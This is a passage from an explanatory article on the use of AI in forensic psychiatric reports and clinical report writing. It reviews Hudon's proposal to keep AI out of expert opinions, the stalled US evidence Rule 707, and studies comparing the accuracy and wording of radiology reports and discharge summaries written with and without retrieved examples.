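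These links lead to the patient's own notes, so they avoid the wrong-case problem. They should also make it faster to check a fact, although neither the study nor the article measured whether doctors catch more errors with them. The links can't show what a draft left out, and they may not expose events in the wrong order, because a draft could link two events to the correct notes and still reverse them. The senior physicians blamed many of the AI errors on confused sequences of events.

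### AI around the report

In forensic psychiatry, Hudon argues for keeping AI out of the opinion altogether. A forensic report is expert evidence that the psychiatrist may have to defend under cross-examination. Hudon proposes "AI around the report", in which AI helps the psychiatrist prepare but does not write the analysis or the conclusion.

The dividing line is whether someone can check the work. A psychiatrist can compare a chronology with the dated records behind it and correct mistakes. The same applies to an index, a transcript or a summary with links to its sources. But deciding whether a witness is credible, or whether an illness caused a crime, requires weighing conflicting evidence, and no record contains the answer. Hudon would therefore exclude AI from judgments about credibility, causation and risk, and from the final opinion.

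Under the proposal, institutions should also test a tool on old or mock cases, including ones with conflicting witnesses and poor records, before using it. For each real case, they should log the model, its version, the source documents and the reviewer's changes. It would make sense to log any exemplars too, so that a reviewer could trace a suspicious sentence.

Errors made in preparation can affect the psychiatrist's opinion. Hudon calls omission arguably the most dangerous error, because a fluent report can leave out a fact that contradicts its conclusion without the reader noticing. A summary can omit such a fact too, and the psychiatrist may then form an opinion without having seen it. In one evaluation Hudon cites, 2 of 100 clinical summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro contained invented information, while 25 had omissions. A psychiatrist who relies on summaries would therefore still have to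 read the original records, which reduces the time saved.

Hudon would allow AI to polish the language once the expert has formed an opinion, but warns that small wording changes can alter how certain or blameworthy something sounds. Checking each claim in the polished version could catch changes such as a dropped "probably".

People who favor wider use can point out that human experts also make mistakes. According to *Large language model approach to uncover reasoning patterns in forensic psychiatric assessment*, experts' reasoning can be opaque, idiosyncratic and hard to reproduce. Hudon accepts that the fair comparison is between two imperfect kinds of reasoning. Another study Hudon cites found 0.23 invented statements per discharge narrative written by GPT-4 Turbo and 0.31 per narrative written by physicians, although the model left out about twice as much.

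In a Dutch hospital's evaluation, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which the AI had written. Correctness and total score did not differ significantly. The AI summaries were more concise but less complete. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI summary in 85.3%, and nine AI summaries were rejected.

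A model is also easier to test in some ways, because a researcher can change one fact in a file and rerun the model hundreds of times, while a psychiatrist would remember the first version. If such tests showed that a model's opinions were more accurate and consistent than experts', a ban on AI-drafted opinions would be harder to justify. The disagreement would then be about whether a model proven reliable can replace an expert who can explain the reasoning and take responsibility for it.

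That evidence doesn't exist yet for forensic opinions. The favorable results come from discharge summaries, which mostly record what happened. Hudon also acknowledges that some of the recommendations rest on principle rather than direct trials in forensic psychiatry. For now, keeping AI out of the opinion is the more cautious choice, as long as someone checks the preparatory work for omissions.

According to Hudon, the Academy of Experts, a body for expert witnesses, treats AI-generated opinions as an extreme risk and considers having AI write an entire report a clear breach of duty. Canada's Federal Court says the summary of methods in an expert report should disclose any use of AI.

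### Court rules on machine-generated evidence

Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence already covers experts who rely on AI. It requires their testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. A psychiatrist whose testimony relies on AI must therefore show that the reliance was justified.

The rules are less clear when no expert presents the output. In a summary reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT had identified the defendant as the perpetrator. Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents this and that the states have not agreed on a solution.

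In August 2025, a federal advisory committee tried to close the gap by publishing a proposed Rule 707 for comment. The rule would have applied Rule 702's standards to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, describes a mixed response in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the problem was already occurring in criminal cases. Most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

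In May 2026 the committee revised the text but decided not to advance it. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead and requires advance notice to the other side. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The draft's explanatory note mentions validation tests and studies showing a low error rate. It also suggests asking whether the system keeps records and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. Those questions would be easier to answer with a log of the prompt, exemplars and model version.

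The draft has not become a rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, an advocacy group's submission. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider effort to write AI rules.

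## Whether retrieval makes reports more accurate

Checking each claim in a draft can show whether that draft is accurate, but testing whether retrieval improves drafts in general requires having the same model write about the same cases with and without the retrieved text. In most published comparisons, example reports brought a draft's wording closer to the expert's, but the evidence that they improve accuracy is weaker. In some tests, the examples led a model to report more true findings but also more false ones.

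### Closer wording at the Mayo Clinic

A real study closely resembles the invented CT case. In *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions*, Sorin, Collins and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-70B write the impression, or conclusion, for CT scans of the lung arteries, which doctors use to look for a pulmonary embolism. The models received the findings section that a radiologist had already written, but not the scans.

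The researchers put 11,399 reports in an archive and kept 599 for testing. They compared three kinds of prompt. The first had no examples. The second had three, five or ten examples, picked at random and kept the same for every patient. The third had the same number of examples, but a search chose the reports whose findings sections were most similar to the new patient's. The researchers also tried three settings for temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words.

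| Model | ROUGE-1 without examples | ROUGE-1 with retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.348–0.366 | 0.441–0.468 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.252–0.374 | 0.365–0.497 |

The ranges cover the different temperatures and numbers of examples. Prompts with retrieved examples scored higher than the other two prompts in every setting, and scored highest with ten examples at a temperature of zero. Fixed examples also helped, but less than retrieved ones.

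Every prompt contained the same findings from the case, so the gain came from closer wording, not better facts. In one case the radiologist wrote "Negative for acute pulmonary embolism" and "No acute findings". With retrieved examples, GPT-4o wrote the same words and scored a perfect 1.0 for overlap. Without examples, it wrote five points, which also mentioned scattered calcified granulomas (small hardened spots, usually left by an old infection) and the absence of strain on the right heart. The two drafts agree about the patient, but the shorter one matched the clinic's habit of leaving minor findings out of the impression.

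That habit is worth learning, because a doctor who reads only the impression needs the important finding first. But text overlap doesn't show whether an omission is sensible or dangerous. In another case, the radiologist wrote a single sentence ruling out an embolism. GPT-4o, with retrieved examples, listed nine points, including a 12 by 7 millimeter thyroid nodule for which it recommended an ultrasound. The draft scored 0.059. A radiologist might find it cluttered, but the low score doesn't mean its findings are wrong.

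A radiologist reviewed the 50 lowest-scoring impressions from each model. GPT-4o's main fault was putting points in the wrong order of importance or adding redundant detail, which occurred in 37 of its 50 impressions. Llama's main fault was truncated or malformed text, which occurred in 34. The radiologist also found invented findings in 5 of GPT-4o's impressions and 9 of Llama's, and omissions in 3 of GPT-4o's and 4 of Llama's.

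We can't tell from these counts whether retrieval raised or lowered the number of errors. Sorin and colleagues report them by model and don't compare errors for the same patients with and without examples. They also chose impressions that shared few words with the radiologist's, so 5 in 50 is not an error rate for all drafts. An impression that wrongly copied "Negative for acute pulmonary embolism" could match the radiologist's in most other words and be left out of the 50. The researchers say that their results do not establish clinical correctness or safety.

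### Relevant sentences against random ones

Liang and colleagues used a better control to test their adaptive CT system. The model triggers retrieval itself, about 1.5 times per report, and receives up to three sentences each time. The researchers tested the trained model with retrieval switched off, with relevant sentences, and with sentences that could not be useful.

| Sentences given to the model | Finding-level F1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
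|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.462 | 0.228 | 0.349 |
| Relevant sentences | 0.480 | 0.242 | 0.354 |
| Random sentences | 0.462 | 0.249 | 0.357 |
| Abnormal findings from the wrong organ | 0.462 | 0.249 | 0.358 |

Random sentences raised both text-overlap scores slightly more than relevant ones did, but they did not change F1. Almost any sentence from a radiology report seems to help the model write like a radiologist. Only the relevant sentences improved the findings, raising F1 by 0.018.

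That gain is uncertain because Liang and colleagues saved versions of the model during training and reported the one with the best F1 on the same scans they used for the comparison. The average also combines very different results for individual findings. Compared with a base model they trained without retrieval, F1 rose from 0.641 to 0.748 for fluid around the lungs, but fell from 0.329 to 0.207 for enlarged lymph nodes and from 0.240 to 0.066 for medical devices. The researchers suggest that the archive had few useful sentences, or mostly negative ones, on the findings whose scores fell. A hospital that cared about misplaced tubes would be better off without this system's retrieval, despite the average gain.

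### More true findings and more false ones

F1 can rise even when a system reports more false findings. Suppose a set of patients has 50 true findings. Without exemplars, a model reports 25 of them and 25 false ones, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. With exemplars, it reports 35 true findings and 40 false ones. Precision falls to 0.47, but recall rises to 0.70 and F1 to 0.56.

In a chest X-ray pilot by Idoko and colleagues, retrieved reports doubled F1 from 0.201 to 0.402, but the share of drafts with at least one unsupported finding rose from 32% to 80%. When the researchers supplied deliberately mismatched reports, F1 fell to 0.043, far below the 0.201 without retrieval. In Liang's chest X-ray study, random sentences did not cause a similar drop, probably because the model was trained with imperfect search results and was given only a few sentences at a time.

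Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the larger study, *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*. They built a system with three additional parts and tested each one on 3,858 X-ray samples. Retrieval alone raised recall from 0.490 to 0.547 and F1 from 0.460 to 0.477, but it also lowered precision from 0.487 to 0.473 and raised the automatically measured hallucination rate from 41.5% to 46.0%. Each of the other two parts had a similar effect on its own, so the problem isn't specific to retrieval. With all three parts, F1 reached 0.483 and the hallucination rate fell to 39.1%.

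Whether it is worth accepting more false findings to catch more real ones depends on how the hospital uses the draft. A radiologist who checks every draft against the scan can delete a false effusion more easily than notice a clot the draft left out. If nobody checks carefully, the false findings will lead to further tests for healthy people. Idoko and colleagues expect most of that harm to fall on patients with normal X-rays.

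### When retrieval arrives with a second model

*MARCH* reports a much larger gain, but its comparison combines the effects of retrieval and revision, because GPT models revise a first draft using similar patients' reports. On 1,564 test scans, the first draft had an F1 of 0.219. One reviser with retrieved reports raised it to 0.332, and the full system, with several revisers and rounds of discussion, reached 0.399. BLEU-1 rose only from 0.469 to 0.482.

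The paper includes no test of the reviser without retrieved reports, so the gain of 0.113 from the first reviser could come from the reports, the reviser or both. F1 stayed between 0.391 and 0.399 across four GPT models, from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5. This suggests, though only indirectly, that the extra findings came more from the retrieved reports than from the revisers' medical knowledge.

The system may have improved its score by borrowing findings from other patients' reports. The published prompt gives a reviser text but no scan, and tells it to look for "discrepancies, conflicts, or inconsistencies" between the draft and the retrieved reports and correct the draft. In the paper's case study, the first draft described normal lungs. The revisers added a few tiny nodules and widened airways, which they could only have taken from other patients' reports or guessed.

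Borrowing could still raise F1 because the search partly relies on findings predicted from the patient's scan, and because the first drafts probably missed most abnormalities, as the competing systems in the same test did (their recall was 0.181 or less). When a draft omits that much, plausible guesses based on similar patients will often be right. The full system's precision was 0.495, so about half of the positive findings in its reports were not in the radiologists' reports.

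### Facts from the case

Facts about the patient usually improve accuracy more than other patients' reports do. In brain MRI tests by Sun and colleagues, facts computed from the scan produced more accurate reports than other patients' reports did, and adding those reports to the facts lowered F1 by 0.015. Replacing the computed facts with correct ones from human annotations raised F1 from 0.775 to 0.879, so reading the scan more accurately would have improved the reports further.

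Sun and colleagues also measured how much their scores vary by chance by retraining the same configurations with different random starting points. They decided to ignore differences of less than 0.01. One retrieval design seemed to gain 0.021, but the gain disappeared when they retrained the model. Many published improvements from retrieval are no larger than that, and most of the papers report a single training run.

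In CLarGen, adding exemplars to the detected findings raised F1, the opposite of Sun's result. The difference may come from training. Sun's model had already learned the form of a report from hundreds of brain MRI reports, whereas CLarGen's writing model had no such training and had to learn it from the exemplars.

Searching a patient's own file has a less consistent record, and helped only some of the models that Kruse and colleagues tested.

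### Reference knowledge

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) found that retrieving reference passages made models' answers slightly less accurate. GPT-4o and a small Llama model each answered 200 medical questions with and without 16 retrieved passages, and 18 medical experts examined the answers. With retrieval, the share of answers the experts judged factual fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama.

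The experts also judged every passage, which helps explain the result. Only 21.8% of the passages contained information needed for a good answer, and for 31% of the questions, none did. A search on whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer. Poor passages also made the models leave out necessary points. When the search found no support for such a point, Llama covered it 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% for the same points without retrieval. This resembles the borrowed omission in report writing, because the model seems to use the retrieved text as a guide to what to cover.

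Kim and colleagues then improved the search by rewriting the queries and filtering out irrelevant passages. All nine models they tested did better with this version than with ordinary retrieval, but the benefit over no retrieval was smaller for stronger models. On published clinical cases, ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.0 percentage points, and the improved version still left it 1.0 point below its score without retrieval. The researchers suggest that strong models have already learned most of what the textbooks contain, so retrieval adds little besides distracting text. They still expect it to help with new guidelines, local rules and a patient's own records, which no model could have learned in training.

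*Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) reported more favorable results. It tested 25 models on 104 questions. Mean accuracy rose from 67% to 75% when the models were given articles retrieved from the radiology reference site Radiopaedia. A radiologist judged the retrieved text fully relevant for only 48 of the questions, and on those accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. Several of the models were very small, and Kim's results suggest that such models have the most to gain.

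The same radiologist also answered the questions, scoring 51% unaided and 68% with the retrieved text. This is good evidence that the text was useful to a reader, although some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions a second time. Answering a question with one correct answer is also easier than writing a report, because the report's writer has to decide which facts matter and describe a patient whom no reference article mentions. In Sun's brain MRI tests, reference knowledge made no measurable difference to the reports.

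### Dossiers for health authorities

Two small studies tested retrieval in health technology assessment, which health systems use to decide whether a treatment is worth paying for. Companies submit long dossiers for assessment, and mistakes in them can affect which drugs patients receive.

Tremblay and Harricharan tested four recent models with and without retrieval in *Does Retrieval-Augmented Generation Improve Artificial Intelligence (AI) Writing Quality*, presented at a conference in November 2026. Each model wrote a strategy for getting one breast cancer drug approved for payment in Canada. With retrieval, average quality rose from 81.1 to 83.5 out of 100. GPT 5.5 gained the most, 4.1 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 the least, 1.5. Writing quality improved by up to 10 points, while scores on some other criteria fell slightly.

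Four AI models graded the drafts without knowing which had used retrieval, and the researchers anchored the scores to one human expert's rating. Two of the graders, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, had also written drafts. The version with retrieval included more than 200 human-written entries on Canadian guidelines and research methods, so the test can't separate the effect of the search from that of the expert advice. One author works for an AI company and the other for a health economics company, and both have a commercial interest in the result. A gain of 2.4 points on one drug is too little evidence to settle whether the dossiers became more accurate.

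In the other study, *Agentic AI Assistant Boosts Writer Engagement and Content Uptake vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Wiehe, Woeste and Cuk randomly assigned professional writers' drafting sessions to one of two tools. The first retrieved text once and then wrote, while the second could go through up to ten rounds of reasoning before it answered. Writers copied 1.7 times as much text from the second tool and preferred its answers 73% of the time.

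The pilot's results cover five of a planned 38 writers. No session used a tool without retrieval, so the pilot can't show whether retrieval helps. It also measured what writers copied and liked, not whether it was accurate, and a writer may copy a fluent mistake as readily as a correct sentence. At most, the results show that these five people found one tool more convenient than the other.

### What human experts have compared

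A non-exhaustive search found no trial in which clinicians or lawyers compared reports without knowing how each was written, and in which the reports differed only in whether the model had seen retrieved examples. Each available study lacks part of this design.

In *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025), one clinician rated a small set of summaries. GPT-4's ratings rose from 2 to 3 on every item when the prompt included one example summary. Gemini's rose less consistently, and its summaries contained more invented content, possibly because details leaked from the example. The example was the same for every patient, so the study tested the effect of including an example, not of retrieving a suitable one.

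Fan and colleagues had two physicians assess drafts for 22 X-ray examinations at a hospital in Dalian, China. The baseline system made an unsupported comparison with an earlier scan in 20 cases, while the full system, which used retrieval, did so in 9. Unsupported statements about devices or procedures fell from 15 cases to 7. But 20 of the full system's 22 drafts still contained at least one incorrect or unsupported statement, compared with all 22 of the baseline's. The two systems also differed in ways other than retrieval, and the researchers could not confirm that the physicians were unaware of which system had written each draft.

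Kim and colleagues had blinded dermatologists judge lists of possible diagnoses for 40 patients. The first three suggestions included an appropriate diagnosis in 72.5% of cases without retrieval, 75.0% with ordinary retrieval and 85.0% with the improved version. The difference between the two kinds of retrieval was not statistically significant, and every version missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six cases. Experts also graded the court documents in the Polish exam described earlier, but its models always used retrieval, so there is no comparison without it.

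### The comparisons side by side

The table groups the studies by what the system retrieved. The first group lists studies of wording before studies of findings and expert ratings. Arrows point from the version without the retrieved text to the version with it.

| Retrieved text | Study | Design | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars | Sorin and colleagues | No, fixed or retrieved examples; 599 CT reports | GPT-4o's ROUGE-1: 0.35–0.37 → 0.44–0.47 | No measure of accuracy across the test set |
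| Exemplars | Liang and colleagues | Retrieval off, relevant or random; 2,987 CT scans | F1: 0.462 → 0.480 | Model version chosen on the same scans |
| Exemplars | *MARCH* | First draft against revised draft; 1,564 CT scans | F1: 0.219 → 0.332 with one reviser | Retrieval and reviser added together |
| Exemplars | Idoko and colleagues | Image only, similar or mismatched reports; 100 X-ray studies | F1: 0.201 → 0.402, or 0.043 if mismatched | One older general-purpose model |
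| Exemplars | Fan and colleagues | Retrieval part added alone; 3,858 X-ray samples | F1: 0.460 → 0.477; hallucination: 41.5% → 46.0% | Automatic labels only |
| Exemplars | Sun and colleagues | Only the added text changes; 130 brain MRI reports | F1: 0.644 → 0.718 | Search used facts from the case |
| Exemplars | Maye-Lasserre and colleagues (CLarGen) | Exemplars added to detected findings; chest CT | F1: 0.408 → 0.497 | Scoring program may favor familiar wording |
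| Exemplar (fixed) | *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* | One example or none | GPT-4's rating: 2 → 3 | One clinician, few summaries |
| Exemplars and statutes | Su and colleagues (JuDGE) | Retrieval added to a fine-tuned model; 501 judgments | Prison-term score: 0.660 → 0.680 | Two sources not tested separately |
| Case evidence | Sun and colleagues | Facts computed from the scan; 130 brain MRI reports | F1: 0.644 → 0.775 | Reports from a single source |
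| Case evidence | Kruse and colleagues | Search of the patient's notes; discharge summaries | Llama 3's average score: 25.9 → 32.3 | Short files; another model got worse |
| Reference knowledge | Kim and colleagues | 18 experts; 200 medical questions | GPT-4o's factual answers: 68% → 62% | Answers, not reports |
| Reference knowledge | *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* | 25 models; 104 radiology questions | Accuracy: 67% → 75% | Answers, not reports |
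| Reference knowledge | Tremblay and Harricharan | Four models; one drug | Quality: 81.1 → 83.5 of 100 | AI graders; commercial interest |
| Both tools used retrieval | Wiehe and colleagues | Two tools in random order; five writers | 1.7 times as much text copied from one tool | No version without retrieval |

### Why the gains are hard to interpret

Several of these comparisons change more than the retrieved text. MARCH adds a reviser, and Tremblay and Harricharan add expert advice. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German legal opinions on 81 cases, the prompt with retrieved statutes is also worded differently because it has to explain what the statutes are for, and even that change can affect the results. A fairer control would keep the same instructions and replace the retrieved statutes with irrelevant ones, as Liang and colleagues did with random sentences.

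When a system uses a detector's findings to retrieve exemplar reports, the exemplars can reveal those findings to the model. Any gain over a prompt without exemplars may therefore come from the detector. To isolate the exemplars' effect, both prompts should include the detector's output. Sun's tests included such a comparison, and the exemplars' advantage disappeared.

The reference reports are often in the same house style as the exemplars. Sorin's archive and test reports all came from Mayo Clinic sites. A model that learns to open with "Negative for acute pulmonary embolism" will score well there, but would score worse at a hospital that uses different wording. Testing with an archive from one hospital and patients from another would show how much of the gain from retrieval comes from matching local phrasing. Fan's test in Dalian did this with an archive of Boston reports. F1 was 0.071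 with retrieval and 0.049 without, but 22 cases are too few to show that retrieval helped.

The reference reports can also contain facts that aren't in the notes. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, point out that a model can then lose points for leaving out facts it never received. Exemplars could distort scores further. If most summaries in the archive recommend a follow-up visit in two weeks, a model may copy that plan, match the doctor's summary and gain points for a statement its notes don't support. Dua and colleagues therefore score supported and unsupported facts separately.

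Measuring whether evidence supports a claim is less useful for a report on one patient when the evidence comes from several. *Cluster-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Hybrid Retrieval for Faithful Medical Report Summarization* (Torabizadeh, Hedjam and colleagues, 2026) reports fewer hallucinations in a test on 150 synthetic patients. Its system groups similar patients and requires each major claim to cite statistics or report excerpts from the group. Such evidence may be adequate for describing the group, but not for a report on one patient.

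**The archive may contain another report on the same patient.** Sorin and colleagues split their data by report, not by patient. Their 11,998 reports covered 10,681 patients, so 1,317 were repeat scans. Depending on how those repeats were spread among patients, 11% to 22% of the reports share a patient with at least one other report. For those patients, the search could return an earlier report that describes the same nodule in nearly the same words. The researchers think this may have modestly favored retrieval. Idoko and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping each patient's studies on one side of the split.

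**Most of the models are old.** Sorin and colleagues used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and Idoko and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5. Exemplars would add less to a model that reads scans well, so the gains in F1 might shrink, as Kim's did for reference knowledge. The gains in wording could last longer, because even a model with more medical knowledge needs examples to match how a particular hospital writes its impressions.
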